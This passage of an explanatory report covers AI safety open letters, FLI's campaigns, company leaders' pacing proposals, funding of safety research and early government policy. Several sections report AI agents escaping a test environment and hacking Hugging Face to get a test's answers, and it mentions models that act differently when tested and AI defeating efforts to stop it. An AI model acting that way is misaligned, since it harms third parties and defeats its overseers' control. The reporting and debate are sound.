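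FLI now demands far more than research. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release. He also wanted governments to make companies liable for harm, prosecute executives whose systems cause significant harm, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the market. He called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

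Some of FLI's policy work concerns present harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. FLI's motive may be partly tactical, since more parents worry about chatbots than about extinction, and one licensing law could address both.

FLI also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading AI companies. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. FLI reported in its summary of the December 2025 edition that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments, and that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time. The graders depend on what companies publish or tell them, so a low grade can reflect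 secrecy as well as carelessness, though a company with a good plan for controlling superintelligence would have little reason to hide it.

The institute has worked on autonomous weapons for almost as long as it has worked on AI safety. In 2015 it published a letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and others. FLI reported that ministers and UN officials there called for talks on a binding treaty to begin that November. Autonomous weapons are a separate problem from superintelligence, but the work has given FLI regular contact with diplomats.

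### Seven statements

The seven statements below span the period from FLI's first conference to the summer of 2026.

| Statement | Organisers | Demand | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Musk |
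| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| Letter on existential threats, February 2024 | The Elders and FLI | Long-term leadership on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | Ban Ki-moon, Richard Branson |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Three research and policy groups | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Hinton, Bengio, Maria Ressa |
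| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company employees, with two non-profits | US support for tools that could slow AI development | Amodei, Jakub Pachocki |

FLI first called for more research, then for a six-month pause, and then for a prohibition with no end date. Apart from Musk, the heads of the leading AI companies signed only statements that did not require them to slow down.

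### From research to a pause

The 2015 letter came out of the Puerto Rico conference. Its signatories recommended more research so that AI systems would do what people want, and attached a list of research questions. They asked nobody to slow down and did not mention extinction, so someone could sign without believing that superintelligence was possible. FLI's first grants followed within months. Two years later it organised the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI development. Company leaders agreed to them, and so did some researchers who doubt existential risk, including Yann LeCun, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

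In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter, much of which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also cites OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and argues that this point had arrived.

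More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, and more than 2,000 within days. Musk was the only company leader to sign, and he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. None of the leading laboratories paused, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

The demand was also hard to apply. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the software company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A company could have trained a model that was better than GPT-4 at some tasks and worse at others, and still claimed to comply.

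### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to make this easier and to show experts how many others agreed.

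The statement set no threshold and did not require anyone to stop work. That helps explain why the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, signed it, as Time reported. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it. It is the clearest of the seven statements on existential risk and among the least demanding.

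The company heads gave up little by signing, but other people could later hold them to what they had signed. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. The employees listed a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" among the risks, and could point out that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged this risk.

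### Appeals to world leaders

The Elders are a group of former presidents, diplomats and campaigners that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. In February 2024 they and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on decision-makers to show "long-view leadership" on four dangers: the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Signatories included Ban Ki-moon, a former UN Secretary-General, and the businessman Richard Branson. FLI lists 2,672 signatures, far fewer than its later superintelligence letter attracted. The appeal grouped AI with three problems that governments already had treaties and agencies for, and it is difficult to trace any decision about AI to it.

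The Global Call for AI Red Lines was more specific. A red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do, or be able to do, whatever the benefit. Examples include bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without permission. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the call, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. They listed dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and human rights violations, so people who cared mainly about present harms could also sign.

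A year later, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre. That is at most a partial answer to the call, because a declaration can't be enforced.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement's context paragraph mentions lost freedoms, economic obsolescence and "even potential human extinction".

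Scientists signed again, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but this time FLI gave equal prominence to people from outside science. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the US armed forces. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, along with Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. Other signatories included the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

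Signatures grew from about 15,000 on the day of release to almost 65,000 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. FLI's list of letters later gave 134,015. One undated count of 71,390 includes 5,000 people who signed the same petition through another campaign group, Ekō. The total is evidence of a successful campaign, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion because anyone could sign.

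The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although some of their researchers did. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that people need to agree on an aim before anyone will work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter. Both points have some merit. A government could not have enacted the statement as written, because someone would first have had to define superintelligence, measure scientific consensus and decide who inspects the data centres. Aguirre's September 2026 list supplied some of the missing policy, but no country had adopted it.

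### The laboratory employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and governance rules for deliberately slowing AI development.

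The signatories of the 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a neutral party to check that every company kept to it. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. His position is reasonably consistent, since he had complained in 2025 that nobody knew how to carry out a moratorium, and the signatories were asking for the means to do it.

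Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list from the day of publication, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August there were 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

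Only a small share of the labs' employees signed the open letter. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. xAI was notably absent. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the percentages suggest.

The letter does not mention extinction. Zvi thinks it is vague about the worst dangers on purpose, so that people who disagreed about them could still sign, and he approves. Nate Soares of MIRI disapproves. He argued that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He also complained that promising better security measures makes the problem sound ordinary, when no such measure would hold a self-improving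 superintelligence. Soares is right that a reader new to the subject could miss the existential concern. But a blunter letter would probably have lost many of the senior signatories whose names made it news.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for the government tools the employees had requested.

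### Four scientists

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought a pause unrealistic, but he signed the statement on extinction that May and went further in 2025 by signing the call for a prohibition. His standing gives his warnings weight, though skill at building neural networks does not by itself make someone good at predicting what society will do with them.

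Bengio signed the pause letter in 2023 and has since worked on how to make AI safe by design. On signing the 2025 statement, he said that scientists must work out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through a fault in the system or malicious use. He also wants the public to have a much stronger say. He thinks there may be only a few years to do this, because AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within that time.

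Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, puts the burden of proof on developers. Companies admit that their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, so he considers it reasonable to require adequate safety measures before they proceed. Regulators treat aircraft and medicines in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for testing, because an aviation authority can observe test flights, but nobody can safely run a superintelligence to see whether it stays under control.

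Tegmark is the most visible campaigner of the four. He and Aguirre argue that controllable tools built for particular problems, such as finding a drug, can provide most of the benefits of AI without a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. This makes the prohibition easier to accept, because it does not oppose AI as such. But the distinction may be hard to maintain, because a system that writes excellent software is a tool by most definitions and can also help build a more general successor. This is presumably why FLI now also wants to halt recursive self-improvement.

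### The company heads

The heads of AI companies have acknowledged catastrophic risk for years while building the technology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that the pace of development might have to slow so that society could adapt. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also supported pacing development that September.

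In a January 2026 essay, Amodei criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as often exaggerated and close to religion or science fiction. He also thought the world was considerably nearer to real danger than it had been in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would not be an existential disaster, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

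His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify what those governments do. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

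Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause made little sense. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so he compares studying their safety to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would be valuable. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a less convincing one about governance. According to the July letter, which Amodei signed, the world has no tools for a coordinated slowdown, and governments could have started to build some in 2023 without waiting for better models.

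Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

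In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes that careful developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it, and that Anthropic spurs on its rivals by racing towards superintelligence itself. Amodei concedes part of the criticism by accepting that being ahead accelerates the field.

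Commercial interest complicates all of these statements. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering when the September essay appeared. Some readers took the essay for marketing. A slowdown that binds everyone would also suit a company in the lead. But giving outsiders access to everything an employee can see is a real burden, and they might well discover embarrassing things. Amodei's motives may be mixed, but the commitment to outside access is more persuasive than his 2023 signature because it lets other people check on him.

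### Those who refuse

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with both about existential risk. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that people and other animals want to survive and outrank each other because evolution gave them those drives, and that engineers need not build them into a machine. LeCun also considers large language models overrated and expects them to reach a dead end. In 2025 he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about the dangers of advanced AI while building it.

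LeCun's point about evolution corrects a popular picture of resentful robots, but the Oxford argument about intermediate goals does not depend on that picture. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no urge to dominate. They were trying to do well on a test, and breaking into another company looked like a way to do it. LeCun could still be right that systems of this kind will never become superintelligent. Their rapid progress since 2025 makes that riskier to assume, but it does not refute him.

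Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had a different objection. FLI's pause letter had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, they replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

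They also objected to how the letter described responsibility, because people who speak of an AI system as an agent with a mind may blame the system instead of the company that built it. In their view, regulators should make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them accountable for the results. They wanted those most affected to have a say, including migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. They added that academics should not decide on everyone's behalf either, because many depend on Silicon Valley for money.

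The reply slightly overstates its case in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it welcomed the letter's proposal on synthetic media. It was also too dismissive of what AI systems might soon do. A program does not need a mind to break into a company's servers, and by 2026 some had done so without instructions. The reply's argument about responsibility has held up better. Saying that OpenAI's agents "escaped" blames the agents, when OpenAI built them, reduced their tendency to refuse and ran the test. FLI seems to have moved in this direction too, since Aguirre's demand that companies and executives be liable is close to what Gebru and her colleagues wanted. Whether concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms is a separate question, which needs evidence about what the public and officials do.

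### What a signature proves

Several signatures on the pause letter were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI has since begun filtering out duplicates and confirming email addresses, and it marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. Early news reports about who had signed are therefore less reliable than the later lists.

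Even a genuine signature doesn't show what the signer meant by it. Tegmark and Russell both signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. In the press release that launched it, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

The text partly supports both Tegmark and Russell. It uses the word "prohibition", which fits Tegmark's reading, but it also says when the prohibition could end, so Russell can treat it as a safety requirement. Russell's reading leaves out the signatories' other condition, strong public support, which a company could fail to win even if it satisfied every engineer. Others in the campaign might therefore want to keep the prohibition after Russell was ready to lift it.

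Comments added by 70 signatories of the 2026 letter showed wider disagreements. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. All of them asked for the tools to slow AI down, but it does not follow that all of them would vote to use those tools.

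The employees also had more to lose than a retired admiral or an actor, because they were questioning the business that pays them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements reduced the risk to employees' jobs, but probably did not remove it for everyone. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, signed publicly and wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made existential risks much more likely.

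## Who pays and who is employed

Until 2023, private donors paid most of the people working full time on AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Public institutes now spend roughly $100 million a year on this work, which a rough estimate puts at about two-fifths of the combined public and private total. Only part of that public spending concerns loss of control over AI.

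### The private donors

Oxford's accounts are the most detailed. According to Sandberg, James Martin's school gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models could fail together. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. The total is about £4.2 million over eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year.

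In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which used it for its first round of research grants. Researchers at FHI in Oxford received $1.8 million from that round.

Open Philanthropy later became FHI's largest funder, granting it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the two grants were more than three times what Martin, Amlin and the private individuals had given combined. Open Philanthropy distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to InfluenceWatch, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says its mission is the same but that it wants to help more donors find causes to fund.

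Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended well over $100 million in grants since 2019. The Cambridge centre he helped to found had received only a little over $200,000 from the fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

The largest single gift went to FLI in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $665 million. That figure is an estimate, because the coins' price changed sharply and FLI could spend only what it got from selling them. Even so, the gift was worth many times the total FHI received in its nineteen years.

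### Counting the people

Nobody keeps an official register of people working on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, put the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. Other estimates of the time also came to about 300, but a commenter who traced them found they seemed to rest on a single database, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

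The author repeated the estimate in September 2025 and arrived at about 1,100 people, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. He searched for organisations with an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. For the non-technical organisations, he often had to guess what fraction of the staff to include.

Sorting his list by type of employer gives the following approximate breakdown.

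| Employer | People, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University centres and research groups | 185 | 17% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 110 | 10% |
| UK, US and EU public institutes | 135 | 12% |
| Others, mostly non-profits and small companies | 680 | 61% |

The list's individual entries are unreliable. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. The list has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It has only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 technical staff at OpenAI, which looks low for companies with thousands of employees.

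The total is probably too low, as several readers argued, because many academics and Chinese groups work on AI safety without using the label. But it overstates concern about extinction, since it includes people who stop chatbots from giving out dangerous instructions.

The trend is more reliable than the totals, although the longer search in 2025 may have found organisations that the first search missed, which would exaggerate the growth. The number of technical staff has grown by an estimated 21% a year. If that continued, there would be about 750 in 2026, but this is an extrapolation.

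### What governments spend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, is the largest public institute with published figures. It had more than 100 technical staff by spring 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Those below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, which is high for a civil servant, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

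Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allotted AISI £240 million in its 2025 spending plans. If this covers four years, as the government's research settlement does, AISI gets about £60 million ($80 million) a year. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million in government backing, without giving the number of years it covers.

Two other figures support this estimate. *AI on a budget*, an Australian news report by Dudley-Nicholson, puts AISI's annual budget at $120 million, presumably in Australian dollars, which would be about £60 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more than three times the staff. That would put AISI's budget between $60 million and $90 million, depending on how one counts CAISI's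 funding, and would mean CAISI has about 30 staff.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding nearer $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and receives about half of one per cent of its budget, which was $1.85 billion according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

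Congress may give the centre more money. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the work would cost.

Other countries spend less. Australia's institute has A$3.5 million this financial year, out of A$29.9 million over four years. Canada's has $50 million over five years.

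The EU AI Office's spending is harder to estimate, because the European Commission funds it from wider digital programmes. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. The September 2025 count includes 50 full-time AI safety posts at the office, a figure based on a guess about how staff divide their time.

Figures for the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) are even less informative about AI. OHCHR gets somewhat over $200 million a year from the UN's regular budget and raises a similar amount in donations, which is more than all of these institutes have together. But that money has to cover torture, detention, discrimination and every other human rights issue worldwide. The totals do not show how many people work on digital technology, let alone on advanced AI.

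### The part that concerns loss of control

Most of the public institutes' work covers several dangers. AISI studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and manipulation of people, as well as whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Its budget is therefore larger than the amount Britain spends on loss of control.

In March 2026 a minister answered a parliamentary question about how the government was preparing for such a loss. He named the AI Security Institute's research and the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people give them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute says the project's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects.

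Some of that money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon and philanthropists also contributed. Britain's largest visible commitment to research on controlling AI therefore depends partly on companies that build AI.

The government's autumn 2026 Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This is closer to a dedicated budget for loss of control, but the unit may spend most of its time on loss-of-control incidents that are very far from existential, such as an agent breaking into a company's servers without instructions.

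HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity and a further £120 million for AISI in the same package. The Treasury did not say how many years the extra money for AISI would cover, or how much of it would go to research on control. On these figures, the government is spending four times as much on biological threats as on rogue agents. This seems reasonable if officials think a pandemic is the nearer danger, but someone who mainly feared superintelligence would probably have divided the money differently.

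Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the new government was disbanding DSIT, the department that houses AISI, and that members of the House of Lords wanted assurances that AISI would not lose momentum.

### Private and public money compared

No published accounts cover all private spending on AI safety, but the headcounts allow a rough estimate if we assume that each person costs $150,000 a year, including salary, office and computing. The true average could easily be $100,000 or $250,000.

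In 2022 about 400 people worked on AI safety, which implies spending of $60 million. There were no national AI safety institutes yet, so they added no public spending. In 2025 about 975 people worked on AI safety outside the British, American and European public institutes, which implies spending of $146 million.

Public funding in the latest year totals about $107 million, excluding the loan. AISI accounts for about $80 million, CAISI for $10 million, Canada for about $7 million and Australia for $2 million. The remaining $7.5 million is an estimate for the 50 posts at the EU AI Office, using the same rate of $150,000 per person as for everyone else.

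| | 2022 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Private spending (estimate) | $60 million | $146 million |
| Public institutes (estimate) | $0 | $107 million |
| Public share | 0% | 42% |

Public money would make up about 50% of the total if each person cost $100,000, and about 30% if each cost $250,000. Under either assumption, its share has grown from almost nothing.

The comparison uses a 2025 headcount but budgets that mostly date from 2026. It counts university researchers as private, although taxpayers fund some of them, and it leaves out the institutes in Japan, India, China and elsewhere. The company figures are probably too low, which would make the public share look too high. The public share of spending on loss of control alone may well be lower than 42%, because much of AISI's work concerns weapons and hacking.

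Britain also accounts for about three-quarters of the public total. The public institutes other than AISI spend about $27 million between them, less than a fifth of the private estimate. The finding that governments now pay for a large part of AI safety therefore mainly reflects British spending.

### Whether donors manufactured the concern

Critics such as Timnit Gebru have argued that wealthy donors close to effective altruism built the field of AI safety with their money. On this view, officials hear so much about extinction because a few rich people have paid for institutes, fellowships and conferences, while research on present harms has had no donors on that scale. Some of the donors also have a financial interest in AI, and talk of machines with godlike powers may make the products they have invested in seem more impressive. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic,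 and Musk helped to found OpenAI before starting an AI company of his own.

Funding is concentrated. The Oxford Martin School supplied about 60% of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding up to 2016, and Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder. An institute that depends so heavily on one donor has good reason not to disappoint it. The number of technical safety researchers started to grow quickly in about 2020, two years before ChatGPT brought AI to most people's attention. Philanthropy probably explains part of that growth, though AI models were also improving fast at the time.

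But the dates contradict the claim that donors manufactured this concern. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge predicted the end of the human era in 1993, long before any of these donors took an interest. Bostrom published his paper on existential risk before Martin's money arrived, and Martin was paying for research on the future in general. The objection also doesn't explain why Hinton left a senior post at Google to speak freely about the danger.

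FHI's defenders add that it depended on donors because public funders would not pay for the subject. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline. FHI had none of these at first, he writes, so its researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant work to bring in money.

The EU funded FHI's project on human enhancement, and the European Research Council later gave FHI €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty. Public funders were willing to support FHI's researchers, but these grants were for related subjects, not superintelligence. This suggests that donors let researchers work on a concern they already had, rather than inventing it.

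That reply explains why the researchers turned to donors, but it does not show that donors had no influence on the research. A funder who never interferes with a paper still decides which applicants get jobs, and researchers who thought AI risk exaggerated were unlikely to apply to an institute devoted to it. The most plausible version of the objection is that donors greatly enlarged an existing concern and influenced which parts of it received attention. Whether or not the concern is correct, this is a reason not to treat the number of researchers as a measure of how many informed people share it.

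Private money also shaped the public institutes through their hiring. Jade Leung, who was AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister in May 2026, had worked in FHI's governance programme. A critic could call this donor influence on government, but it could also have happened because officials suddenly needed expertise that only private donors had paid people to acquire. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

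Public money would make researchers less dependent on a few donors, but governments have interests too. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that by November CAISI's staff answered to the White House and it had no permanent leader. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the government's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. An official there who wanted to criticise either company would have to consider that the laboratory uses tools the company provides.

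## What national governments have written, funded and enacted

The United States mentioned human extinction from AI in an official report in 2016, and Britain opened a public institute to study advanced AI in 2023. The European Union's rules on advanced AI, which cover loss of control, have applied since August 2025. Since 2024, China's official texts have mentioned machines seizing control from people. By December 2026, none of the four had prohibited superintelligence or required companies to get a licence before training the most capable models.

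### Early texts, 2016 to 2021

In October 2016 a committee of federal officials under President Obama published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They described the intelligence explosion and wrote that, at worst, it could leave humans extinct. But they judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. They agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. They thought the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the concerns were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on more capable ones.

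That position was reasonable when nobody had a powerful general model to test. It is weaker now because some measures under discussion, such as a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, would make little sense if the fear were baseless.

At the same time, the Obama White House published a research plan calling for work on AI that rewrites its own software, including ways to confine such systems and teach them human values. Officials attached no budget to this work, so the administration spent nothing specifically on the risk it had named.

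A 2016 draft of a European Parliament resolution on robotics warned that AI might outgrow human control and threaten humanity's survival. The version that members adopted in February 2017 kept only the remark that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, so it does not count as naming the risk.

Britain's *National AI Strategy* (2021) committed the government to taking seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability that does not pursue what people intend. Officials promised to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments. The strategy was mostly about skills, investment and growth, so it counts only as naming the risk.

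### Britain founds an institute

In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's government in Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, published by the Government Office for Science that October, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from a highly capable AI system that was misaligned or badly controlled, though it noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. To pose such a threat, it said, the AI would need some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and a way to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

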